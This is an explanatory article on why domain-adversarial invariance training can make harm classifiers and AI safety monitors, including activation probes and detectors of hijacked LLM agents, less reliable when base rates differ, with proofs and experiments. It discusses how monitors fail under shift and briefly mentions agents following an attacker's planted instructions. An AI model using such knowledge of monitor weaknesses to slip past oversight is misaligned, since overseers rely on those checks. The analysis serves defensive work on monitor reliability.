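# When invariance training makes safety classifiers more fragile

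## What is invariance training, and why apply it to a harm classifier?

Invariance training is a family of machine-learning methods that push a model to treat data from different sources alike. It is usually used to help a classifier trained on a population with labelled examples work on one without them. Online platforms and AI companies constantly face this problem with harm classifiers, the models they rely on to label a text, a prompt or a whole conversation as harmful or harmless. They train these classifiers on whatever labelled text is available, such as old moderation decisions or academic collections of tweets, and then have to use them on different data.

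A domain is a population or source of data, such as a platform, a dataset, a language community, or a period. The source domain supplies the labels for training, and the target domain is where the classifier must work. A harm classifier that runs on live traffic is called a monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind's account of its own monitors, covers a kind called the probe. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Because the model computes them anyway, the probe requires almost no extra compute.

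### Base rates, thresholds and precision

A harm classifier gives each item a score and flags every item whose score reaches a threshold. Its true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of harmful items that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. A lower threshold raises both. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, and unlike the other two it depends on the base rate π, the share of all items that are harmful:

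precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Suppose that 30% of a company's labelled training data is harmful but only 2% of its live traffic is, and that the classifier has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 on both.

| Per 10,000 items | Training data (30% harmful) | Live traffic (2% harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 3,000 | 200 |
| Harmful items flagged | 2,700 | 180 |
| Harmless items flagged | 350 | 490 |
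| Precision | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Overall error | 6.5% | 5.1% |

The classifier is the same in both columns, but on live traffic nearly three in four of its flags are wrong. To restore a precision of 0.89 without missing more harm, the company would have to cut the false positive rate by a factor of 21, to about 0.24%. Overall error is nonetheless lower on live traffic. A classifier that never flagged anything would have an even lower error, 2%, so accuracy is a poor guide wherever harm is rare.

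The gap between 30% and 2% is realistic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. About 3.4% of randomly sampled production text fell into any undesired category, compared with about 40% of the samples chosen for labelling by active learning, which favours items with high or uncertain scores from the current model. Some categories were far rarer, such as self-harm, which appeared in 0.04% of sampled user prompts. The Taiwanese data for *TWGuard* (2026), a safety filter for local language use, was 7.2% unsafe. A version of the filter trained on this natural mix had higher precision and a lower false positive rate than one trained on balanced classes, but slightly lower recall.

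This problem often doesn't show up in test sets. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that are following an attacker's planted instructions. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a random attacked session outscored a random clean one about 88% of the time. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Changing only the proportion of hard cases among the harmless sessions moved its precision between 0.039 and 0.117, so precision depends on the kind of harmless sessions a monitor processes as well as their number.

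In an audit commissioned by a software company, Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, found that a commercial text-safety service had a precision of 95.7% for English social-engineering messages on a balanced test set. For traffic that is 1% harmful, his conservative lower bound on precision was 8.3%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an enforcement precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Those figures cover enforcement as a whole, so they are not directly comparable, but they give an idea of what a large platform aims for.

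### Covariate shift, label shift and conditional shift

Here x is an item and y is its true label. Three kinds of change between domains have standard names, and each leaves something different unchanged.

Under covariate shift, the mix of items changes, but the probability that a given item is harmful, p(y|x), stays the same. A classifier trained on tweets and then used on long documents faces roughly this kind of shift. Markov and colleagues found that inputs in their production traffic were much longer than those in public datasets, which often came from Wikipedia or Twitter. Google DeepMind's probes that were trained on short inputs failed on long ones.

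Label shift is a change in the base rate of harm while the distribution of items within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate it with a pneumonia outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but it looks the same on an X-ray. In moderation, label shift would occur if a gang of scammers joined a marketplace and sent ten times as many scam messages, using scripts the classifier was trained on. Lipton and colleagues show that a fixed classifier's true and false positive rates stay the same under label shift, because its output depends on the label only through the item. The table above relies on this result. The meaning of a score does change, however. In the example, the odds of harm fall from 3:7 to 1:49, so a message with an even chance of being harmful in the training data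 has a chance of about 1 in 22 on live traffic. An operator who knows the new base rate can correct for this change.

Conditional shift is a change in p(x|y), meaning that harmful or harmless items start to look different. *DriftGuard* (2026), which presents a framework for updating toxicity classifiers, gives coded harmful language and identity-targeted abuse as examples, and warns that they can become more common while the overall distribution of text barely changes.

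Real cases mix the three kinds of shift. OpenAI's active learning raised the share of harmful items in the labelled pool, which is label shift. It must also have filled the pool with harmless items that look suspicious, so the harmless items there were probably atypical, which is conditional shift.

### How domain-adversarial training works

The best-known form of invariance training is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, set out in full. It needs labelled items from the source and unlabelled items from the target, and it has three parts. A feature extractor turns each item into a list of numbers, its features. A label predictor reads the features and estimates whether the item is harmful. A domain discriminator reads the same features and estimates which domain the item came from.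 One round of training goes like this:

1. The feature extractor computes features for some source items and some target items.
2. The label predictor classifies the source items, the only ones with labels. Its mistakes give the label loss, L_y.
3. The discriminator assigns every item to a domain. Its mistakes give the domain loss, L_d.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the label predictor to lower L_y and the discriminator to lower L_d. It adjusts the feature extractor to lower L_y and to *raise* L_d.

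With θ_f, θ_y and θ_d for the adjustable weights of the extractor, the predictor and the discriminator, the combined loss is

E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ·L_d(θ_f, θ_d)

where L_d adds the discriminator's average loss on source items to its average loss on target items. Training looks for a saddle point: θ_f and θ_y that make E as small as possible, against a θ_d that makes it as large as possible. If it succeeds, the discriminator does no better than chance, and the engineers can throw it away. The extractor and the label predictor go into service.

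The opposing goals in step 4 would be awkward to program by hand. Ganin and Lempitsky had solved this in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) with a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator. The layer passes features forward unchanged, but when the algorithm works backward to calculate how each weight should change, the layer flips the sign of the discriminator's signal. Adjustments to the extractor that would have made the domains easier to tell apart now make them harder to tell apart, and ordinary training software can train the whole network together.

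The weight λ controls how much training prioritizes making the domains indistinguishable relative to classifying harm correctly. When λ is zero, the discriminator has no influence on the features, and training is ordinary. When λ is high, the extractor will discard information about harm if that makes the domains harder to distinguish. Choosing λ is hard in practice because engineers lack the labels they would need to tell which value works best on the target domain.

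Ganin and colleagues first demonstrated the method on a toy problem. The source domain was two interlocking crescents of points, one for each label, and the target domain was a copy rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network learned to classify the source domain but misclassified part of the target, while DANN classified both perfectly. But each crescent had 150 points in each domain, so the base rate was one half in both, and the demonstration could not have exposed problems caused by unequal base rates.

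Other methods replace the discriminator with a direct measure of distance. CORAL (correlation alignment) matches the covariances of the features, which describe how they vary together, across domains. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average features of the two domains after a transformation that turns differences in the shape of the distributions into differences in their averages. OpenAI's moderation team used a variant of DANN that estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the points in one distribution must be moved to match the other. In their standard forms, all these methods perform marginal alignment, which means they match the overall distribution of features without taking into account which items are harmful.

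A company may also have several labelled datasets (the sources) but no sample of its future traffic (the target). The discriminator then learns to tell the sources apart. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, point out that the original justification for DANN no longer applies, because it concerned the distance from source to target. They develop a new justification for several sources, but it still includes a term for the distance between the target and a set of distributions built around the sources. Aligning the sources with one another does not necessarily reduce that distance.

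### The bound behind the method

The original justification is a theorem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how badly a classifier h that does well on a source S can do on a target T. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, their answer is

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + J

The first term is the error on the source, which labelled data can measure. The second is a distance between the domains. Take any two classifiers of the kind under study and compare how often they disagree on S with how often they disagree on T; d is twice the largest gap that any such pair can produce. It needs no labels. Researchers usually estimate a close relative of it by training a classifier to separate source items from target items. If that classifier errs at a rate e, the estimated distance is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when it is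 guessing and 2 when it is always right. The last term, J, is the best joint error: the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of that kind can reach. (Most papers write λ for it, a letter that DANN already uses for its weight.)

To prove this, let g be the classifier whose error rates on the source and target sum to J. On the target, h's error rate is at most g's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. By the definition of d, that disagreement rate is at most ½·d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, it is at most the sum of their error rates. Together, these inequalities show that h's target error rate is at most its source error rate plus ½·d plus J.

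Measuring J requires target labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues published an earlier version of the theorem in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), where they assumed that this joint error was small for any reasonable choice of features. Their motivating example was a spam filter that moves to a new user, since people broadly agree on what spam is. The assumption left source error and domain distance as the "two main terms".

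Their experiment was consistent with this. They trained a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, on financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts. With the raw features, training loss was almost zero but the domains were easy to separate (a distance of 1.796 out of 2), and the tagger mislabeled 25.3% of the words in the abstracts. Random combinations of the features reduced the distance to 0.223 but lost most of the information the tagger needed, and the error rose to 56.1%. Features that kept both training loss and distance low gave the lowest error, 21.6%.

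DANN follows this recipe closely, with L_y representing the first term of the bound and the discriminator representing the second. But J depends on the features as well as the task, so it changes as the extractor changes the features, and it can grow while both of the terms that engineers watch are falling. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proved that this is a real problem when base rates are unequal. The bound is also weak for monitors because it limits only overall error. At a base rate of 2%, a classifier that flags nothing has an error of only 2%, so even a very tight bound would not guarantee good precision or recall.

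### Why the method appeals to moderation teams

A new platform, or an old one in a new language, has plenty of text and hardly any labels. DANN is designed for this situation. Markov and colleagues had about 90,000 labelled public examples, but models trained on public data did poorly on their production traffic. When they added 100,000 unlabelled production samples and the adversarial loss, the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.063 to 0.281 for self-harm and from 0.165 to 0.453 for extremely graphic violence.

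The benefit shrank when the training set also included synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled production samples. Invariance training then raised self-harm detection only from 0.621 to 0.632 and lowered detection of hateful content from 0.843 to 0.818. The team suspected that the model had failed to find features that worked very well on both public data and production traffic.

Invariance training is also attractive because it could protect against shortcuts. Harm classifiers readily learn cues that identify a dataset instead of cues that identify harm. OpenAI's testers found that an early model gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because many of its hateful examples came from academic collections of short tweets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 datasets to measure the effect in probes that detect malicious prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe reached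 an AUROC of 0.996 when test items came from the same datasets as the training items and 0.912 when the whole test dataset was excluded from training. A separate classifier could identify the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. A probe can score well on such a collection by learning that anything formatted like an Enron email is harmless.

Invariance training targets cues such as email formatting. If no discriminator can tell the Enron emails from a collection of jailbreak prompts, the label predictor can't rely on that formatting. But six of Fomin's datasets were entirely malicious and five were entirely benign. Between a malicious dataset and a benign one, any feature that reveals the label also reveals the dataset, so the adversarial loss penalizes that feature as strongly as it penalizes the formatting.

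## Why do aligned features force errors when base rates differ?

A classifier that makes no mistakes flags the same share of items as are harmful. If 30% of the training data and 2% of live traffic are harmful, it flags 30% of the training data and 2% of live traffic. But a harm classifier's output depends only on the features. Once invariance training has given those features the same distribution in both datasets, the classifier flags the same share of each, so at least one of the two flag rates is wrong. If a flag rate is off by 10 percentage points, the classifier has mislabelled at least 10% of the items in that dataset.

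### A bound from counting flags

Zhao and Gordon (2019) expressed this observation as an inequality in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. Their paper is about demographic groups, but the proof holds for any two domains.

The proof measures alignment by the total variation distance (TV) between the source and target feature distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one event. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The source and target have base rates π_S and π_T, and the classifier flags shares q_S and q_T of their items.

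1. Within a domain, each false alarm adds one flag to the correct number and each miss removes one. So q − π equals the share of items wrongly flagged minus the share of items missed. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, which means that |q − π| is at most the error rate.
2. "The classifier flags this item" is an event that depends only on the features. No such event can differ in probability between the domains by more than TV, so |q_S − q_T| ≤ TV.
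3. By the triangle inequality, |π_S − π_T| ≤ |π_S − q_S| + |q_S − q_T| + |q_T − π_T|.
4. Replacing each term on the right with its limit from steps 1 and 2 gives |π_S − π_T| ≤ error_S + TV + error_T.

Rearranged, this is

error_S + error_T ≥ |π_S − π_T| − TV

The bound holds for any network, training method or amount of data, so a larger model or sample cannot avoid it. It also holds whether the domains differ by label shift, conditional shift or both. Zhao and Gordon also show that the bound cannot be improved in general. For example, if every item in one domain is harmful and none in the other is, a classifier that flags everything has errors of 0 and 1, and their sum equals the bound.

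Skipping step 2 leaves a sharper version, which Zhao and Gordon also state:

error_S + error_T ≥ |π_S − π_T| − |q_S − q_T|

An operator can measure both flag rates without labelling anything, which makes this version the more useful one in practice.

### The running example under perfect alignment

Suppose a company's training data is 30% harmful and its live traffic is 2% harmful. If the features are perfectly aligned, the total variation distance (TV) between their distributions is 0, so the error rates on training data and live traffic must add up to at least 0.28, the difference between the two base rates.

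Suppose the classifier is perfect on the training data. It flags 3,000 of every 10,000 training items, and therefore 3,000 of every 10,000 live items. At most 200 of those flagged live items are harmful, so it wrongly flags at least 2,800, or 28% of live traffic, and its precision is at most 6.7%.

If the classifier is instead perfect on live traffic, it flags 200 of every 10,000 items in each domain, so it misses at least 2,800 of the 3,000 harmful items in every 10,000 training items. A flag rate between 2% and 30% causes errors in both domains. At 10%, the classifier misses harmful items that make up at least 20% of the training data and wrongly flags at least 8% of live traffic.

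The training procedure, not the inequality, more or less determines which of these happens. All the labels come from the source, so training lowers the source error and the mistakes occur in live traffic.

The ordinary classifier in the previous section's table had error rates of 6.5% and 5.1%, which sum to 11.6%, less than half of what perfect alignment would force. It flagged 30.5% of the training data and 6.7% of live traffic, so its features can't have been aligned. Features that allow a perfect classifier must have a TV of at least 0.28. Given equal numbers of training and live items, the best possible discriminator is right with probability ½ + TV/2, which is at least 64% for such features. DANN trains the extractor to lower that probability to 50%.

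Suppose a region of feature space contains all the harmful training items and no other training data. Those items make up 30% of the training data, so alignment requires the region to contain 30% of live traffic too. Even if every harmful live item lands there, harmless messages amounting to 28% of live traffic must land there as well, and the adversarial loss rewards the extractor for moving them in.

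The same features then imply different probabilities of harm in the two domains. A training item in that region is certain to be harmful, while a live item there has at most a 1 in 15 chance of being harmful. *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (2021) describes the general pattern, in which aligning the features when only the base rate has changed creates a new mismatch in the probability of a label given the features.

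Luo and Ren (2024) prove in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose there are two classes, and that harmful items have the same feature distribution, p₁, in both domains, while harmless items have p₀ in both. The difference between the overall distributions is then (π_S − π_T)·(p₁ − p₀). If the base rates differ (π_S ≠ π_T), this is zero only when p₁ and p₀ are identical, in which case the features carry no information about harm. So aligning the overall distributions either misplaces some items or destroys the distinction the classifier needs. Luo and Ren also prove that, with unequal base rates, no choice of features can make the joint distribution of features and labels match across domains, because the features can't change how many items are harmful.

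Before anyone reads it, a message from the training data is 15 times as likely to be harmful as a live one, so the domain is itself evidence of harm. Aligned features remove the information about where the message came from. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for a broader class of problems, in which an unobserved cause affects both the inputs and the outcome and varies between environments. They prove that good prediction then requires learning relationships specific to each environment. In one of their simulations, the outcome rose with the input inside every environment, but a regression on the pooled data learned that it fell. Three well-known methods for generalizing across environments behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of each environment to the regression restored the correct direction.

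### When harm is rare

Most harms are much rarer than 2%. Suppose that 1% of source examples and 0.1% of target examples are harmful. Under perfect alignment, the floor is 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009, which looks negligible.

Precision and recall are a better guide. Let q be the flag rate that the two domains share. In the target, at most 0.1% of all items are correct flags, so precision there is at most 0.001/q. In the source, the classifier catches at most a share q of all items, so recall there is at most q/0.01. Multiplying these limits cancels q:

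precision_T × recall_S ≤ π_T / π_S = 0.1

A classifier that catches all the harm in the source therefore has at most 10% precision in the target. One with perfect precision in the target catches at most 10% of the harm in the source. If the operator balances source recall against target precision, both can reach about 32%.

| Flag rate in both domains | Highest recall in the source | Highest precision in the target | Lowest possible sum of errors |
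|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 0.3% | 30% | 33% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 100% | 0.9% |

The floor on error depends on the difference between the base rates, while the cap on precision and recall depends on their ratio. When harm is rare, the difference is small even if the ratio is large.

When harm is rare, the features must also be aligned extremely closely before the result forces any errors. At a TV of 0.009, the error floor is already zero, even though the best discriminator between source and target would be right only 50.45% of the time, an edge that would take tens of thousands of test items to detect. Slightly closer alignment does impose a limit. At a TV of 0.005, a classifier that catches all the source harm must flag at least 0.5% of the target, which caps its precision there at 20%. But at a TV of 0.05, which most engineers would regard as excellent alignment,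 the argument imposes no limit.

### The Jensen–Shannon version

Later papers on domain adaptation more often cite a different inequality, Theorem 4.3 of Zhao and colleagues. It replaces total variation with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2,

D_JS(P, Q) = ½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the average, over draws from P, of the logarithm of how much likelier the draw is under P than under M. With logarithms to base 2, D_JS runs from 0 to 1. It is the number of bits that one draw reveals about which of two equally likely distributions it came from. Its square root, d_JS, obeys the triangle inequality, and the theorem uses it in that form:

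error_S + error_T ≥ ½·(d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²

Here d_JS(labels) compares the true labels in the source with those in the target, and d_JS(features) does the same for the features. The theorem requires the labels to differ at least as much as the features do. Its proof follows the same route as the counting argument:

1. The classifier computes its flags from the features, and processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. So the JS distance between the flags in the two domains is at most d_JS(features).
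2. By the triangle inequality, d_JS(labels) is at most the distance from source labels to source flags, plus the distance from source flags to target flags, plus the distance from target flags to target labels.
3. A lemma by Lin (1991) implies that D_JS is never larger than TV. Between the labels and the flags in one domain, TV is |q − π|, which is at most the error rate. The JS distance between them is therefore at most the square root of the error rate.
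4. Together these give d_JS(labels) ≤ d_JS(features) + √error_S + √error_T.
5. For any two non-negative numbers, √a + √b ≤ √(2(a + b)). Applying this, moving d_JS(features) to the left and squaring both sides gives the theorem. The squaring is where the proof needs the condition on the labels.

In the running example, D_JS between the labels is 0.123. Under perfect alignment, the theorem's lower bound on error is half of that, about 0.06, while counting flags gives 0.28. In the rare-harm case, the two bounds are about 0.0015 and 0.009. The theorem's bound is weak mainly because steps 3 and 5 of the proof replace quantities with much larger ones. For example, if the source error is zero, step 5 is unnecessary and step 4 gives a target error of at least 0.123, which is twice the theorem's bound but still less than half of 0.28.

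Zhao and Gordon point out that when the features match exactly, the total variation floor is always at least as high as the JS floor. With partial alignment, the JS floor can be higher. If the features in the running example had a TV of 0.28 and a JS distance of 0.24, counting flags would give a total variation floor of zero, and the JS theorem would give a floor of about 0.006. That difference is too small to matter much, so counting flags is the better choice for an engineer who wants a number.

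Zhao and colleagues also considered separate feature extractors for the source and the target, which other researchers had proposed as a more flexible design. The bound doesn't change, because the proof never assumes a shared extractor. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to any number of classes, to items whose labels are partly random, and to a popular variant of DANN in which the discriminator reads the features multiplied by the classifier's own predictions. Matching these products across domains also matches the flag rates, because the predictions are computed from the features too. The theorem therefore applies to this variant even though it looks as if it should respect the difference between classes.

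### Equal base rates are not enough

Aligning features can be unsafe even when the base rates are equal, as Zhao and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example.

Source items are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are harmful. Target items are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 are harmful. The base rate is one half in both domains. A classifier that flags everything between −½ and 3/2 makes no errors in either domain, so the lowest possible joint error, the term J in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, is zero.

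Now suppose the extractor adds 1 to every source item and subtracts 1 from every target item. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no discriminator can tell them apart. But harmful items lie above ½ in the source and below ½ in the target. Any decision a classifier makes about a given point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a classifier with no errors on the source gets every target item wrong. The error rates in the two domains always add up to 1, which is no better than tossing a coin in both.

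Both lower bounds are zero here because the base rates are equal, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs isn't the tightest possible. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds, but J has risen from 0 to 1.

A better extractor would subtract each target item from 2, instead of subtracting 1 from it. The target would still be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but its harmful items would be above ½, as in the source, so one classifier could be perfect on both domains. Both extractors have the same label loss and domain loss, so DANN's training objective gives no reason to prefer this one to the one that gets every target item wrong.

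Zhao and colleagues then prove an upper bound that makes the missing condition explicit. Let f_S and f_T be the labelling functions, meaning the probability that an item with given features is harmful in the source and in the target. Then

error_T ≤ error_S + d(S, T) + min(E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|)

The distance d is closely related to the one in Ben-David and colleagues' bound and is zero when the features match. The last term is the average disagreement between the labelling functions over source items or over target items, whichever average is smaller. In the counterexample the functions disagree everywhere, so the three terms are 0, 0 and 1. Unlike J, the last term doesn't depend on which kinds of classifier the engineer considers, but measuring either one requires target labels.

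The same formula shows how tight the floor is in the running example. Suppose the aligned features put 30% of each domain, including all the harmful items, into one region. In that region, f_S is 1 and f_T is 1/15, and everywhere else both are zero. The average disagreement between them is 0.30 × 14/15 = 0.28. For a classifier with no source error, the upper bound on the target error is therefore 0.28, which equals the lower bound from counting flags.

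Covariate shift makes the last term vanish on the raw inputs, and many methods rely on it vanishing for the features too. For example, *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trains an extractor on unlabelled data from both domains with an adversarial loss, then fits a classifier to labelled source data. Its guarantee for the target domain assumes that the features have the same distribution in both domains and that the probability of a label given the features is also the same. Averaging that probability over the features gives the base rate, so the two assumptions imply equal base rates, and the guarantee does not cover the company in the running example. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by replacing the distance between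 feature distributions in the bound with a distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels, which stays large when the base rates differ.

### Lost information and missing support

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019), written at the same time, studies the same problem by examining the information the extractor discards.

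An extractor that discards information restricts the classifiers that engineers can build on it. This restriction cannot increase the distance d between the domains, which is a maximum over pairs of classifiers, and it cannot decrease J, which is a minimum over classifiers.

Their example uses a square, which is easier to follow with moderation labels. Suppose each message has a length, from short to long, and a level of threat, from mild to severe. In both domains, severe messages are harmful, mild ones are not, and half of all messages are harmful. In the source, all the severe messages are short and all the mild ones are long. In the target, all the severe messages are long and all the mild ones are short.

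The extractor may keep only one of the two measurements. Whether it keeps threat or length, the features have the same distribution in both domains, and a classifier fitted to the source is perfect there. The training losses are therefore identical for the two extractors, as in the one-dimensional example. On the target, the classifier that uses threat is still perfect, but the one that uses length, which flags short messages, gets every message wrong.

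This example satisfies covariate shift, and an ideal invariant representation exists. Johansson and colleagues stress that these conditions still aren't enough for invariance training or any other method, because "short messages are harmful" fits the available data exactly as well as "threatening messages are harmful". This is the shortcut problem again, but invariance training can't help here because both domains have the same mix of lengths, so length doesn't distinguish them.

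The trouble in the example comes from a lack of overlap, since the source contains no long threatening messages. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives a general form of the argument. Two possible targets can have the same labels everywhere except in a region that the source labels don't cover, where their labels are opposite. The source data are the same in both cases, so a learner that relies on them must produce the same classifier. Whatever it predicts in that region, the classifier is wrong about at least half of the items there for one of the two targets.

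Where the domains do overlap, Johansson and colleagues argue that matching the distributions is unnecessary. The support of a distribution is the set of items that can occur under it. If the source's support covers the target's, engineers can reweight the source items to resemble the target, and with enough data this leads to the right classifier. Their own upper bound on the target error has three parts:

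- the source error, after reweighting each item by how much commoner its features are in the target than in the source, wherever the source has enough data to do so;
- a penalty for the share of the target that falls where the source has too little data;
- the extra error on the target that results from information the extractor has discarded.

Engineers can estimate the reweighted error and the penalty without target labels. They can't observe the additional error from discarding information, though it is zero if the extractor is invertible, meaning one could reconstruct the item from its features.

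If the company in the running example faces pure label shift, the source already covers the target, the support penalty can be zero, and aligning the features solves a problem the company doesn't have. Distance measures can be misleading about coverage. Johansson and colleagues constructed two pairs of domains, one in which the source covered the target completely and one in which it missed part of the target. MMD, a standard distance for alignment, was smaller for the pair with the gap. Their own measure of missing support was 0 for the covered pair and 0.33 for the other.

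One of their experiments suggests that the failure can occur even when the features keep most of the relevant information. They trained DANN on images of handwritten digits and removed more and more digit classes from the target, so that its label proportions moved further from the source's. Target accuracy fell steadily. They then kept DANN's features and fitted a new final classifier to target labels. It did almost as well as a network trained entirely on target labels. Most of the information about the digits had therefore survived in the features, but the classifier fitted to the source mapped them to the wrong labels. This fits the labelling-function account better than the lost-information account.

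### How far the theorems reach

Both theorems show that better alignment raises the lowest possible sum of source and target errors, but neither proves that the actual errors rise. The papers state the stronger claim anyway. Zhao and colleagues write that, when label distributions differ a lot, minimizing the source error and the distance between features "will only increase the target error", and Tachet des Combes and colleagues conclude that better alignment means a worse joint error. If the actual sum is 0.40 and the minimum rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the classifier needn't get any worse, and it may get better if alignment also removes some unrelated problem. The evidence that the stronger claim sometimes holds comes from Zhao and colleagues' digit experiments, not the proof. In those experiments, target accuracy peaked early in training and then declined.

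The bounds also concern the sum of the source and target errors, and most companies care only about the target error, since misclassifying old training data harms nobody. A monitor with perfectly aligned features could still make no errors on the target if it made enough errors on the source. We shouldn't expect this, because training uses source labels, and the monitor would have to fail at the only classification task whose error can be measured during training.

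In practice, it is hard to tell how well the features are aligned. A discriminator may do no better than chance because the features match or because the discriminator is weak. Zhao and Gordon note that discriminators of limited capacity achieve only approximate alignment. The error floor depends on the true TV between the feature distributions, which may be much larger than the discriminator's performance suggests, so a floor calculated from that performance can be too high.

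Methods with the same goal can also differ in how much accuracy they lose. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) compared DANN with another adversarial method on digit images while varying the gap between the label distributions. Both methods got worse as the gap grew, but the new one performed better than DANN at the same gap, even though it did not correct for label shift. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) studied which combinations of accuracy and invariance are attainable and showed that several existing algorithms fall short of the best available trade-off. Some of an aligned classifier's error can therefore be avoided without giving up any alignment.

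In some transfers, an alignment method is also the only one that works. *MASH-Bench* (2026) tests classifiers of mass-shooting risk on a different data source from the one they were trained on. In the new source, most of the recorded attributes were "Unknown". CORAL and importance weighting failed to transfer, while DANN, in its best configuration, found 47% of the incidents in the highest risk category. That recall is modest, and it doesn't show how many false alarms DANN raised. Still, the impossibility theorems don't imply that DANN must do worse than the alternatives on every dataset with unequal base rates.

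Sicilia and colleagues reply most directly to the theorems. They say that, as far as they know, it is unclear how much discarding information raises the joint error in practice. They add that it is hard to test whether the labels differ more between domains than the features do in JS divergence, as Theorem 4.3 requires. They therefore assume that the joint error stays small, and they refer readers with a known large label shift to the reweighted version of DANN by Tachet des Combes and colleagues.

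Their point about the size of the harm is fair, since no theorem here predicts it. Their point about testing applies less to the flag-counting version, which needs no condition on the features. Suppose the company finds that its aligned classifier flags 30% of the training data and 12% of live traffic, and a small random sample suggests that 2% of live traffic is harmful. The harmful rates then differ by 0.28 and the flag rates by 0.18, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.10. Precision on live traffic can't exceed 2/12, or about 17%. To find out how many of the errors alignment caused, the company would have to train the same classifier with and without the adversarial loss and compare the two on labelled live traffic.

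## What happens in controlled experiments when label proportions shift?

The theorems set a minimum for the combined error of an aligned classifier, but they don't predict how large its errors will be. Researchers can measure those errors by changing the mix of classes and comparing results with and without alignment. Most of these experiments use images, because image labels are plentiful and rarely disputed.

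### Handwritten digits

Zhao and colleagues tested DANN on MNIST and USPS, which contain images of handwritten digits, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They shrank every image to 16 by 16 grey pixels so that one small network could process all three datasets, and ran four transfers between them. In each transfer, accuracy on the target rose quickly, peaked within about ten iterations and then declined gradually. Accuracy on the source improved throughout.

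An engineer without target labels would see only source accuracy improving and would have no reason to stop training. Finding the peak in target accuracy requires target labels, which DANN is supposed to make unnecessary.

The natural differences in label proportions between these collections are modest. Based on the standard class counts, the total variation distance between the labels of MNIST and USPS is about 0.09, mainly because USPS has more zeros and ones. The flag-counting argument extends to ten classes if this distance replaces the difference in base rates. With perfectly aligned features, the two error rates would therefore add up to at least 0.09.

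Zhao and colleagues then increased the difference in label proportions in two experiments. In the first, they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and kept all of USPS as the target, which raised the distance between the label distributions to about 0.34. In the second, they used only zeros and ones and removed 70% of the zeros from the source, so that zeros made up about 21% of the source and 54% of the target. In both cases, target accuracy again declined after its peak, and the effect was stronger than in the original runs. These results are averages over five training runs, which varied by much less than the decline.

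The experiments support the theory but don't isolate the cause. Zhao and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the unadapted network as a single level rather than a curve over training, so it is unclear how much that network would also have declined as it overfitted to the source. The runs with altered proportions also used more powerful networks than the original ones, so the class mix wasn't the only thing that changed. The digit experiment by Johansson and colleagues isolates the effect of the class mix better because it varied the proportions in steps, removing more and more classes from the target. A more direct test would correct the class mix, leave the alignment method unchanged, and check whether accuracy recovers.

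### RLSbench

Tan, Peng and Saenko (2019) ran an early comparison of ten adaptation methods on tasks where both the appearance of the items and the label proportions changed, and found most of the methods "very fragile". In one setting, the classes that were common in the source data were rare in the target data. A company that trains on a pool enriched with harmful examples is in roughly the same position.

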